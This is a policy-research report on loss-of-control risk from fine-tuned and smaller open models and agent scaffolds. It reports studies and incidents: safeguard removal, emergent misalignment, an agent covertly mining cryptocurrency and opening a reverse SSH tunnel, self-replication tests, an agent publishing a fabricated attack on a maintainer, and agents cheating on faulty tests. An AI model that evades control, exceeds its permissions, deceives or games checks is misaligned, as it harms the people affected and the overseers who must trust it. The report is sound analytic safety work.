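In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that people can weaken a model's safety training by accident. They fine-tuned Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the responses from 1 to 5. The share with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A second harmless dataset had a slightly smaller effect.

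Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may partly forget its safety training while it learns something else, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with its training to refuse. Checking the data for harmful content wouldn't prevent this, because the data contains none. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier work in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety.

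People can also remove safeguards deliberately. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers managed this with all 21 of the open-weight models they tested. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much difference it makes. They estimated a model's "effective dangerous capability" as

E = compliance × accuracy

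where compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers, and accuracy is its score on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge. The safety gap is the difference in E with and without safeguards.

The tests covered Llama-3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Most of the original Llama models complied with under 5% of requests about biological weapons. Without safeguards, compliance reached as much as 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, so the safeguards had suppressed the models' knowledge without removing it. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. The gap between a model with and without safeguards is the rise in compliance multiplied by accuracy. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% at both sizes, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77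 for the largest.

The gap grew with model size in both families, but two families are too few to establish a general rule. The measure is only a proxy, because it multiplies willingness to answer dangerous questions by knowledge shown on mostly harmless ones. The main lesson for developers is that testing a model with its safeguards on reveals little about what a modified copy can do. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that leading open-model developers tested modified copies, although Meta's 2026 framework includes such a test.

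This is strong evidence about misuse, but its connection to loss of control is an inference. An agent that refuses less might be more likely to obey instructions a stranger has hidden in a web page, or a reckless owner's order to keep running no matter what. But refusing a harmful request is different from refusing to stop. A more compliant model could even be easier to shut down, though neither study tested that.

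### More capability

Fine-tuning can also make a model better at carrying out tasks. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min et al., 2025) trained three small open models on harmless demonstrations of web tasks, then measured how many ordinary and harmful web tasks each model completed.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
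| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

In these web tests, only Llama refused less after the training, although Hahm and colleagues describe a general loss of refusals. GLM and Qwen refused slightly more, yet GLM completed twice as many harmful tasks as before and Qwen four times as many. Lost refusals can't explain those increases, so the more likely reason is that both models had become better at completing the tasks they attempted.

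This matters for loss of control because a developer may release a model partly because tests show it is a poor agent. The original Llama model failed almost 98% of ordinary web tasks, but after some harmless training it completed more than a fifth of them. The five-person firm's agent escaped by opening a cloud account and starting a server, which are tasks of the same general kind.

Hahm and colleagues didn't test whether the models could copy themselves or evade their owners, so it is still an inference that fine-tuning makes escape more likely. The models they tested were also weak by 2026 standards. A leading open model can already do many web tasks on release, so a small firm's fine-tuning would probably improve it less.

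### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can make a model misbehave even without a harmful request. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026; first reported in February 2025), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband.

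Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time after this training and never before it. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and under 10% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

In control experiments, the effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as from their content. Later work that they cite found that such training strengthens certain internal features, including one for a "toxic persona", which then affect unrelated answers.

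Emergent misalignment is also different from a loss of refusals. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests didn't show the same broad misbehaviour. A firm that checked only whether its fine-tuned copy still refused to help with crimes could therefore miss the problem. Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only when a prompt contained a particular word, which the same check could miss.

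Training the five-person firm's model this way would cost about $1 in computing at Heim and Koessler's prices, if each of the 6,000 examples were 500 tokens long. It would use less than a five-millionth of the compute at which the EU's one-third rule would normally make the firm a provider.

### Replications on open models

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, give the best reasons for doubt. They note that the original team chose its eight questions after seeing interesting answers, and that 48 questions fixed in advance gave a rate of 6%, compared with 20% for the original eight. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, twice each. To isolate the effect of the security flaws, they compared every model with a copy trained on secure code.

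Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times. Three more did so once. The two models and an early version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which became misaligned once, were the only open models tested with more than 200 billion parameters. Misalignment tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the intended skill.

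Betley and colleagues had concluded from their Qwen experiments that early stopping wouldn't be a simple fix. Schreiber and Goldstein tested more models, so their result is better evidence about insecure code, but it doesn't hold for every kind of data. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and no early stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of the task performance.

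The broadest test on open models so far is EMERGE, a benchmark that Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, published in November 2026. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, such as insecure code and incorrect financial advice, and tested the resulting 104 derivatives on 3,202 items. The items cover eight behaviours, including deception, dangerous content and hostility to humans. For each behaviour, they calculated

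Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the share of responses that show the behaviour. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. They excluded test items from the same field as the training data, so a model trained to give bad medical advice couldn't score badly just by giving more of it.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with Llama-3.3-70B at 0.306 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.079. But Gemma's shift in deception was 0.425, well above its average. If it had deceived in half of cases before the fine-tuning, that shift would bring the rate to about 71%.

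Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between susceptibility and size. This conflicts less with Schreiber and Goldstein's findings than it seems to, because none of the eight models had more than 70 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects from insecure code only above that size. In EMERGE, insecure code produced no misaligned answers on the original eight questions, averaged over the models, and most of the large shifts came from other data.

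Some of the extreme scores may have ordinary explanations. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points of general ability, so incompetence may explain part of its bad score. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture that the fine-tuning method only partly altered, so its near-perfect score may not mean that it would resist other methods. Each model was also trained only once on each dataset, and Schreiber and Goldstein's repeated runs show how much results can vary.

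Other experiments confirm that narrow fine-tuning can make models much more misaligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%. If Meta scores honesty in the same way, the fine-tuned model would still pass the 40% threshold in Meta's framework. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), even models whose early training had made them better behaved became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

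### Derivatives as agents

Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, so a model that says AI should enslave humans may not have acquired a goal of doing so. They also warn that their tests may not predict practical harm. Loss of control depends more on what a fine-tuned copy does when it has tools and a task than on what it says.

In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B on different sets of about 1,000 records of an agent using tools. In one set, the agent sometimes did something harmful, such as shutting down another agent's process or using resources without permission. Dixit then ran each fine-tuned copy 1,000 times in a scenario where an agent could leak confidential information.

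| Training data | Runs in which the agent leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful records with the harmful actions deleted | 24.6% |
| Harmful records | 24.9% |

Deleting the harmful actions made almost no difference, so something else in the records must have passed on the tendency. Even harmless records more than doubled the rate when another AI model had written them. This is worrying for small firms, because AI-written training data is cheap and a firm that read through it would see nothing wrong. Standard tests would be little help either, because general knowledge didn't suffer and scores on broad safety tests fell by similar amounts in all the derivatives, however much they leaked.

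The results closest to loss of control were much more reassuring. Blackmail stayed below 3%. In scenarios that gave the agent a chance to undermine oversight or copy itself elsewhere, neither the original model nor any derivative did either. But with 100 runs, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Dixit also used only one model and a single prompt for each main test, and a different prompt might have given quite different results.

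There is therefore some evidence that fine-tuning changes what agents do, but no evidence that it makes them resist shutdown or try to escape, and few experiments have tested for this. EMERGE leaves multi-turn conversations to future work. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn almost any agent task into a test of whether the agent obeys a request to stop, but leaves models that acquired misaligned goals in training to later studies. None of the experiments described here followed a derivative that ran for days with a budget and a memory, as the five-person firm's agent does.

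### Ordinary fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune models aren't trying to make them dangerous. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or fewer than 1 in 60. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) later found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards, but 8,164 of them held compressed copies of models, so the number of distinct models is smaller. Both papers counted only public uploads.

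The data that produces emergent misalignment is also unusual. In most of these experiments, every training example was bad. One follow-up that Betley and colleagues cite found that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. A few mistakes in a company's records are therefore unlikely to cause it. In EMERGE, derivatives trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no shift. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment is usually strongest on tasks like those in the training data, and that further training on good examples reduces it broadly.

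Fine-tuning on the five-person firm's invoices and customer emails probably weakened the model's refusals somewhat, but it probably didn't cause emergent misalignment. Given Hahm's and Dixit's results, the firm would have more reason to worry if it had included records of earlier agents at work, especially ones another model had written. The firm's model has 100 billion active parameters and may have more than 200 billion in total, which would put it in the size range where Schreiber and Goldstein found the most consistent effects.

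The firm could take precautions that require little extra work. It could save several versions during training and use an early one that can do the task. It could also mix in examples of safe behaviour, which cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to about 20% in Qi and colleagues' experiment. Hahm and colleagues sharply increased refusals by adding a short, automatically chosen phrase to the start of an agent's responses, which reduced ordinary performance by about 2%. But these measures mostly address harmful answers and harmful requests, whereas the firm's problem was an agent it couldn't stop.

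To find out whether fine-tuning had made that more likely, the firm would have to test both the original and the derivative inside its own scaffold, interrupting tasks with orders to stop. If the derivative ignored 1 in 200 such orders, 100 tests would have only a 39% chance of revealing a failure, and the firm would need about 600 for a 95% chance.

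## Loss-of-control behaviour in models below the thresholds

In December 2025, researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an AI agent they were training had mined cryptocurrency on their training servers without anyone asking it to. The agent, ROME, is an open model far too small to trigger the safety duties in state or EU law. Their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), is mainly about methods for training agents and describes the incident in a section on training data.

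### The ROME incident

The team was training the agent by reinforcement learning on tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The researchers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but the violations kept recurring across several training runs. They compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. They could see in the logs that the agent itself had started the actions that caused the traffic. In one case it had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection made from inside a network that can let an outside computer bypass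 the firewall. It had also diverted some of the training chips to cryptocurrency mining.

The tasks didn't include opening a tunnel or mining, and neither was necessary to complete them. The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, a term that does little to explain them. The published account doesn't include the logs or any figures for how often this happened or how much the agent mined. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agent was pursuing money or other resources, or just trying commands that resembled its training data.

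On Stix and colleagues' scale, this incident counts as a deviation because it did limited harm and the team kept control of its servers. It is still more direct evidence about loss of control than a chatbot's alarming answers, because the agent acted on real infrastructure and the people in charge initially misread the cause.

The team responded by building training tasks with hidden security traps, such as a coding job in which altering a protected system file looks like a shortcut. It paired these tasks with examples of an agent finishing the job safely, then trained ROME on those examples. The paper's main evaluation covers tool use, general agent tasks and command-line work, so it doesn't establish whether the new training stopped the behaviour. The team has since put ROME into production.

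### ROME's training compute

The team built ROME on a model from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family. It has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. The team doesn't name the exact base model, but the size matches Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models described in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba trained all of them on about 36 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives

C = 6ND = 6 × (3×10^9) × (3.6×10^13) ≈ 6.5×10^23

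The ROME team then trained the model on about 800 billion more tokens, which added 1.4×10^22 operations and brought the total to about 6.6×10^23. That is about 1/15 of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 1/150 of the 10^26 threshold in California and New York.

This estimate leaves out the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but these would have had to use about 14 times as much compute as all the earlier training to bring ROME up to the EU threshold. It also leaves out the compute that larger models used to write some of the training data. One of those models, Qwen3-Coder-480B, has 35 billion active parameters, so at two operations per active parameter per token, it would have used about 2×10^22 operations to write 300 billion tokens of examples. That would hardly change the total.

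At Heim and Koessler's prices, the computing for the original training would cost about $450,000, and for the 800 billion extra tokens about $10,000. A small company could afford the extra training. If it did that training on the same base model, it would use about 2% of the original compute, far less than the one third at which the EU would normally treat it as a new provider.

### Who had to report it

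None of the AI rules covered so far would have required the team to report the incident.

| Rule | Why it required no report |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | It was not yet in force, and ROME is below 10^26 operations |
| New York's RAISE Act | It takes effect in 2027 and has the same threshold |
| EU AI Act | Only providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents |
| US federal testing programme | It did not exist yet, and it concerns voluntary testing before release |
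| Frontier safety frameworks | They are company policies and bind only the companies that adopt them |

Even if the model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, the mining would not have been a reportable loss of control in California, because nobody was injured. The EU's rules might have applied to a model above 10^25, because the AI Office counts cyberattacks as serious incidents and the agent apparently probed an internal network. Lowering the compute thresholds would therefore do more to reveal such incidents in the EU than in California.

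General cybersecurity law may fit better, since it doesn't depend on training compute. China, for example, requires companies that run networks to report serious cybersecurity incidents. It is unclear whether this incident was serious enough to require a report, because the team published no estimate of the damage.

The public knows about the incident because the researchers chose to describe it, but it drew wide attention only in March 2026, when Axios published *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

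### Early tests of self-replication

The published account doesn't mention ROME copying itself to another machine. Other researchers have tested that ability directly.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in 2024 that two open models, Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, could replicate themselves, with success rates of 50% to 90% (Freiberger, *Why Your Local AI Just Learned to Self-Replicate*). In a 2025 follow-up, the smaller Qwen2.5-32B succeeded 70% of the time (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). But the researchers had given the agent direct access to the machine that would hold the copy, so the test showed that a fairly small model could copy files and start a program, not that it could find or break into a computer.

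RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides self-replication into four stages: obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, installing them on a new machine and staying there. Given ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. AISI found that leading models were good at obtaining computing power, for example through cloud providers' websites, but struggled to install copies and keep access. It cautioned that a model might pass every task separately and still fail to complete the whole sequence.

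RepliBench's results come from frontier models, so they aren't direct evidence about small ones. They do suggest that opening an account with a second cloud company, the first step in the five-person firm's incident, was one of the easier steps.

### Small open models in 2026

In a May 2026 test, Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade Research told an agent to break into a server, copy its own weights and scaffold there, and start the copy. They counted a run as successful if the copy answered requests. The results below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

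| Open model | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 of 124 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 of 26 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 of 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 16 | 33% |

Qwen3.6-27B had the best result and the fewest total parameters. It would need about 62 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3, so Qwen3.6-27B is probably below that threshold and almost certainly below 10^26. The other three models have fewer active parameters and would need over 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^25.

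OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs, the same rate as Qwen3.6-27B, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%. Both closed models were copying Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. The match between GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B is only approximate, since with 48 runs Qwen3.6-27B's true rate could be from about 22% to 47%.

Counting refusals as failures would lower the rate to 27% for Qwen3.6-27B and 7% for the 122-billion-parameter model. But the refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the researchers described the task. Fine-tuning can also weaken them, so the higher rates may be more relevant to fine-tuned copies.

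In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with the four machines located on three continents. After the first instruction, each copy attacked the next machine without human help. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts thought it was too soon to panic, but one emphasised how quickly success rates had risen. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, had a success rate of 6%.

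*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports Anthropic's tests on much cheaper hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters got another AI model running on 8 of 9 types of device. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps in replication but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2, a larger open model that may be above the EU threshold, could complete a simplified version of the whole process. It reached all eight emulated Android devices in four of five trials, according to Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026). It reached seven in the fifth, and the model it was installing had only 8 billion parameters, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). The trials are therefore better evidence that GLM-5.2 can complete the process than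 that the small models it installed could continue it alone.

Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. A small model that copied itself onto smart devices would run slowly. Their team ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and it produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token plan takes about 43 minutes. A network of two million such devices, the size of the Kimwolf botnet, would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end Nvidia chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*.

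*Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) tested whether models could write a self-replicating program from scratch. The program had to produce a copy that could produce another working copy. Two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters succeeded, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The researchers also ran 18 compressed models on their own computers. None succeeded, and the researchers concluded that models small enough to run locally can't yet do this. That may not hold for long, since Air and colleagues consider Qwen3.6 27B, one of the two that succeeded, small enough for a high-end consumer graphics card.

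Even the largest companies may not delay a release when scores on these tests rise. Air and colleagues point out that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the capabilities that trigger its stronger safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases.

### Help from the researchers

These experiments made replication easier than it would be outside a laboratory. Air and colleagues gave the agent the address of a server with one simple weakness, no active defences and login details stored where the agent could find them. The server also had suitable chips and enough disk space. Air and colleagues think finding and getting into such machines on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle. In Anthropic's test of GLM-5.2, the devices had an access port that required no password, so Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper bound.

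Defenders would have some advantages too. Model weights are large files, and internet providers could notice TV boxes sending them to one another. A transfer between two rented servers would be harder to spot, because AI companies move such files all the time. Air and colleagues estimate that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. The ROME team had a managed firewall and staff who could investigate its alerts, but a five-person firm might not.

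As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a case of an AI model spreading from machine to machine and staying out of human control. Zhou and Freeman wrote in October that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

The replication tests also measured ability, since the researchers told the models to copy themselves. Evidence on whether models would do so unprompted is mixed. UK AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, but Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a computing cluster and were under operational pressure, such as a threat to the service they were running. ROME's agent acted without instructions but is not known to have copied itself, and Qwen3.6-27B copied itself after being told to. There is no public case of a small model copying itself without instructions outside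 an experiment.

The five-person firm's incident would be such a case, and it would avoid the main obstacle that Air and colleagues identify, because an agent with a budget can rent a suitable server instead of finding one to break into. But the copy would last only while somebody paid for it. Renting the two chips that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs costs $5 to $8 an hour, so $1,000 would keep a copy of that model running for five to eight days. The firm's model is probably larger and would use up the money faster. To run for longer, the copy would need to earn money or take computing power from someone else, and ROME's mining suggests that even a small model might try.

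## OpenClaw and other agent scaffolds run by individuals

A model only produces text. To copy anything, the models in the replication tests needed an agent scaffold, which is software that carries out the commands a model writes. The best-known free scaffold is OpenClaw, which people install on their own computer or a rented server and control through a messaging app such as WhatsApp.

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 under another name. By early March 2026 it had 247,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. The online guide Agentic AI reported 373,000 in May. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use, but small businesses and freelancers do run OpenClaw, for example to find potential customers. In March, the Chinese government moved to restrict its use at state agencies and banks.

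### How the scaffold works

OpenClaw's *Agent loop* documentation describes what happens each time the agent runs:

1. A message or a timer starts the run.
2. The scaffold builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the conversation so far and files in the agent's workspace.
3. It sends the prompt to a model, which returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command to execute.
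4. It checks that the request has the right format, carries it out and adds the result to the conversation.
5. It sends the longer conversation back to the model and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the model gives a final answer.
6. It saves the conversation to disk.

The check in step 4 catches badly formed requests but doesn't stop harmful ones that are well formed, so permissions have to limit the harm. The agent can run commands, read and write files, use the network and send messages. By default, it runs commands on the owner's machine without asking for approval, and the sandbox is off until the owner turns it on. The OpenClaw project says it left out the approval step intentionally because it assumes a single trusted owner, and it advises people to start with "the smallest access that still works".

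The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture* explains that OpenClaw keeps continuity by reading and writing memory files, while the model's weights never change. One of these files, the "soul" document, sets the agent's personality, and the default version includes an invitation for the agent to revise it. An agent's behaviour can therefore drift over several weeks even though the underlying model is still the one its developer tested.

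The agent also runs when nobody has sent it a message. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* page, the scaffold starts the agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist, which owners can ask the agent to update. Owners get no message from these runs unless they change the settings. The agent can also create scheduled jobs that continue after the original task ends.

An owner can stop a run at any time. By default, each attempt with a model times out after 48 hours, and a backup model can then start with a new 48-hour limit. Stopping a run does not stop the agent, because a scheduled job can start another run.

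Changing the model OpenClaw uses takes a small edit to a settings file. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* shows how to connect OpenClaw to a downloaded copy of Qwen3.6-27B, the open model that copied itself most often in Air and colleagues' tests. OpenClaw's *Local Models* guide recommends at least about $30,000 of hardware for running models locally, partly because smaller models are easier to manipulate with hidden instructions, but owners can ignore this advice. OpenClaw stops the agent from using its settings tool to loosen the rules on running commands, but lets the agent change its own model.

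### The attack on a volunteer maintainer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small improvement to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code. In a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), he explains that the maintainers had received so much poor AI-written code that they required every change to involve a human who understood it.

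Willison (2026) reported that the agent responded with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The 1,100-word post included invented facts. The agent later published an apology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*.

Shambaugh investigated the incident in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. GitHub's records showed that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in.

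The agent's owner came forward anonymously six days after the attack and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The owner had told the agent to manage its own reminders and blog about its work, and usually answered its questions about maintainers' comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the owner told it to act more professionally and left it running.

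The soul document, which the owner published, contained no instruction to harm anyone and none of the usual tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards, but it called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down. The owner didn't know when that last instruction was added, so the agent may have written it.

Most of this account cannot be verified. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. He has no logs beyond the agent's activity on GitHub, and the owner has a reason to play down their involvement.

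If the owner's account is true, nobody was effectively directing the agent, but the owner could have shut it down at any time. The incident therefore falls short of loss of control as defined here. Shambaugh had the strongest reason to stop the agent but didn't know who ran it. GitHub could have suspended the agent's account. The companies supplying its models could have cut it off, but the owner had switched between several companies, so none of them saw everything the agent did. The owner ran the agent in a sandbox with its own accounts, which protected the owner's personal data but not Shambaugh.

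Another February case involved a willing owner who didn't know what his agent was doing. Jack Luo, a computer science student, said he had set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do. It created a profile for him on a dating site and began screening matches without his explicit direction. Luo could stop the agent only after he had discovered the profile.

### Compute spent while running

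A scaffold also determines how long a model can work on a task, which can greatly affect what it can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports tests from 2026 in which researchers varied the number of tokens an agent could use. They measured the agent's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, based on how many hours the task would take a skilled human. On narrow hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14.

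That increase required no further training. If the five-person firm gave its model 50 million tokens for a task, at two operations per active parameter per token, the run would take

2 × 10^11 × (5×10^7) = 10^19 operations

This is a sixth of the compute the firm used for fine-tuning and one three-millionth of the original training compute. It would cost $7 at Heim and Koessler's prices. The actual cost would probably be several times higher, because running a model tends to use chips less efficiently than training does, but a small firm could still afford it.

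The benefit of extra compute varies by task. Increasing the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, but on a health benchmark every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program and seeing whether it fails. The firm's escape consisted of steps that an agent can easily check, such as starting a new server.

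A developer that tests a model with a small token budget can miss an ability that an owner later finds by letting the model use more tokens. In one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so this problem is likely to grow. The tests covered leading models, and small open models could gain less.

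### Cheating that spreads between agents

MJ Rathbun's owner said the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, before the attack. It isn't known whether this affected its behaviour, but there is experimental evidence that agents copy one another's misconduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents.

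Vaid gave agents programming problems and checked their solutions with tests, one of which was faulty. Agents could stay honest by submitting a correct solution and accepting the failure, or by pointing out the fault. They cheated if they tailored their code to pass the faulty test, against the instructions. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file. After each round, the file listed every teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated, even though the file was still empty and they had no one to copy. A further experiment showed that the cause was one sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

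Seeing a teammate cheat had an even larger effect. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Similar behaviour has appeared outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that picked up fraudulent proofs from a shared library. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board, but cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. That objection applies less to Vaid's result, because the agents that copied their teammates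 had rarely cheated alone.

A developer testing one agent at a time would have measured the 7% and missed the increase. A sentence of instructions and a shared file caused the increase. Both are part of the scaffold, and an owner can add either in a minute. But cheating on a coding test is very different from resisting shutdown, and nobody has shown that shutdown resistance spreads in the same way. The experiments also used frontier models, so small open models might behave differently.

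### Regulating companies instead of models

An owner can give an agent a new tool, a larger token budget or a team of other agents without adding training compute, so these changes don't count under SB 53 or the EU's one-third test. Someone who writes a scaffold may never have trained a model.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating large AI companies instead of their models, because risk increasingly depends on scaffolds and on the computing power used to run a system. Hundreds of small models working in parallel aren't necessarily safer than one large model, even if each took less compute to train. Some risks come from a company's conduct instead of a model's properties, such as when a company quietly abolishes an internal safety check.

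Their sample law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a company might have to disclose dangerous new capabilities at regular intervals and report any major decision that could cause severe harm, whether it described the decision as releasing a new model or as putting an old one into a new system. US law already regulates many banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change quickly.

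This law would fix some of the problems with SB 53. A company with $2 billion in revenue and a frontier-quality model trained with 8×10^25 operations is exempt in California, but this law would cover it if it spent enough on research. The regulator could also examine the company's agents, including those it uses only internally.

The sample wording counts only spending on developing or training models toward the $1 billion, so a company could spend $2 billion on agent software for other developers' models and arguably remain exempt. Lawmakers could fix this by counting spending on scaffolds too.

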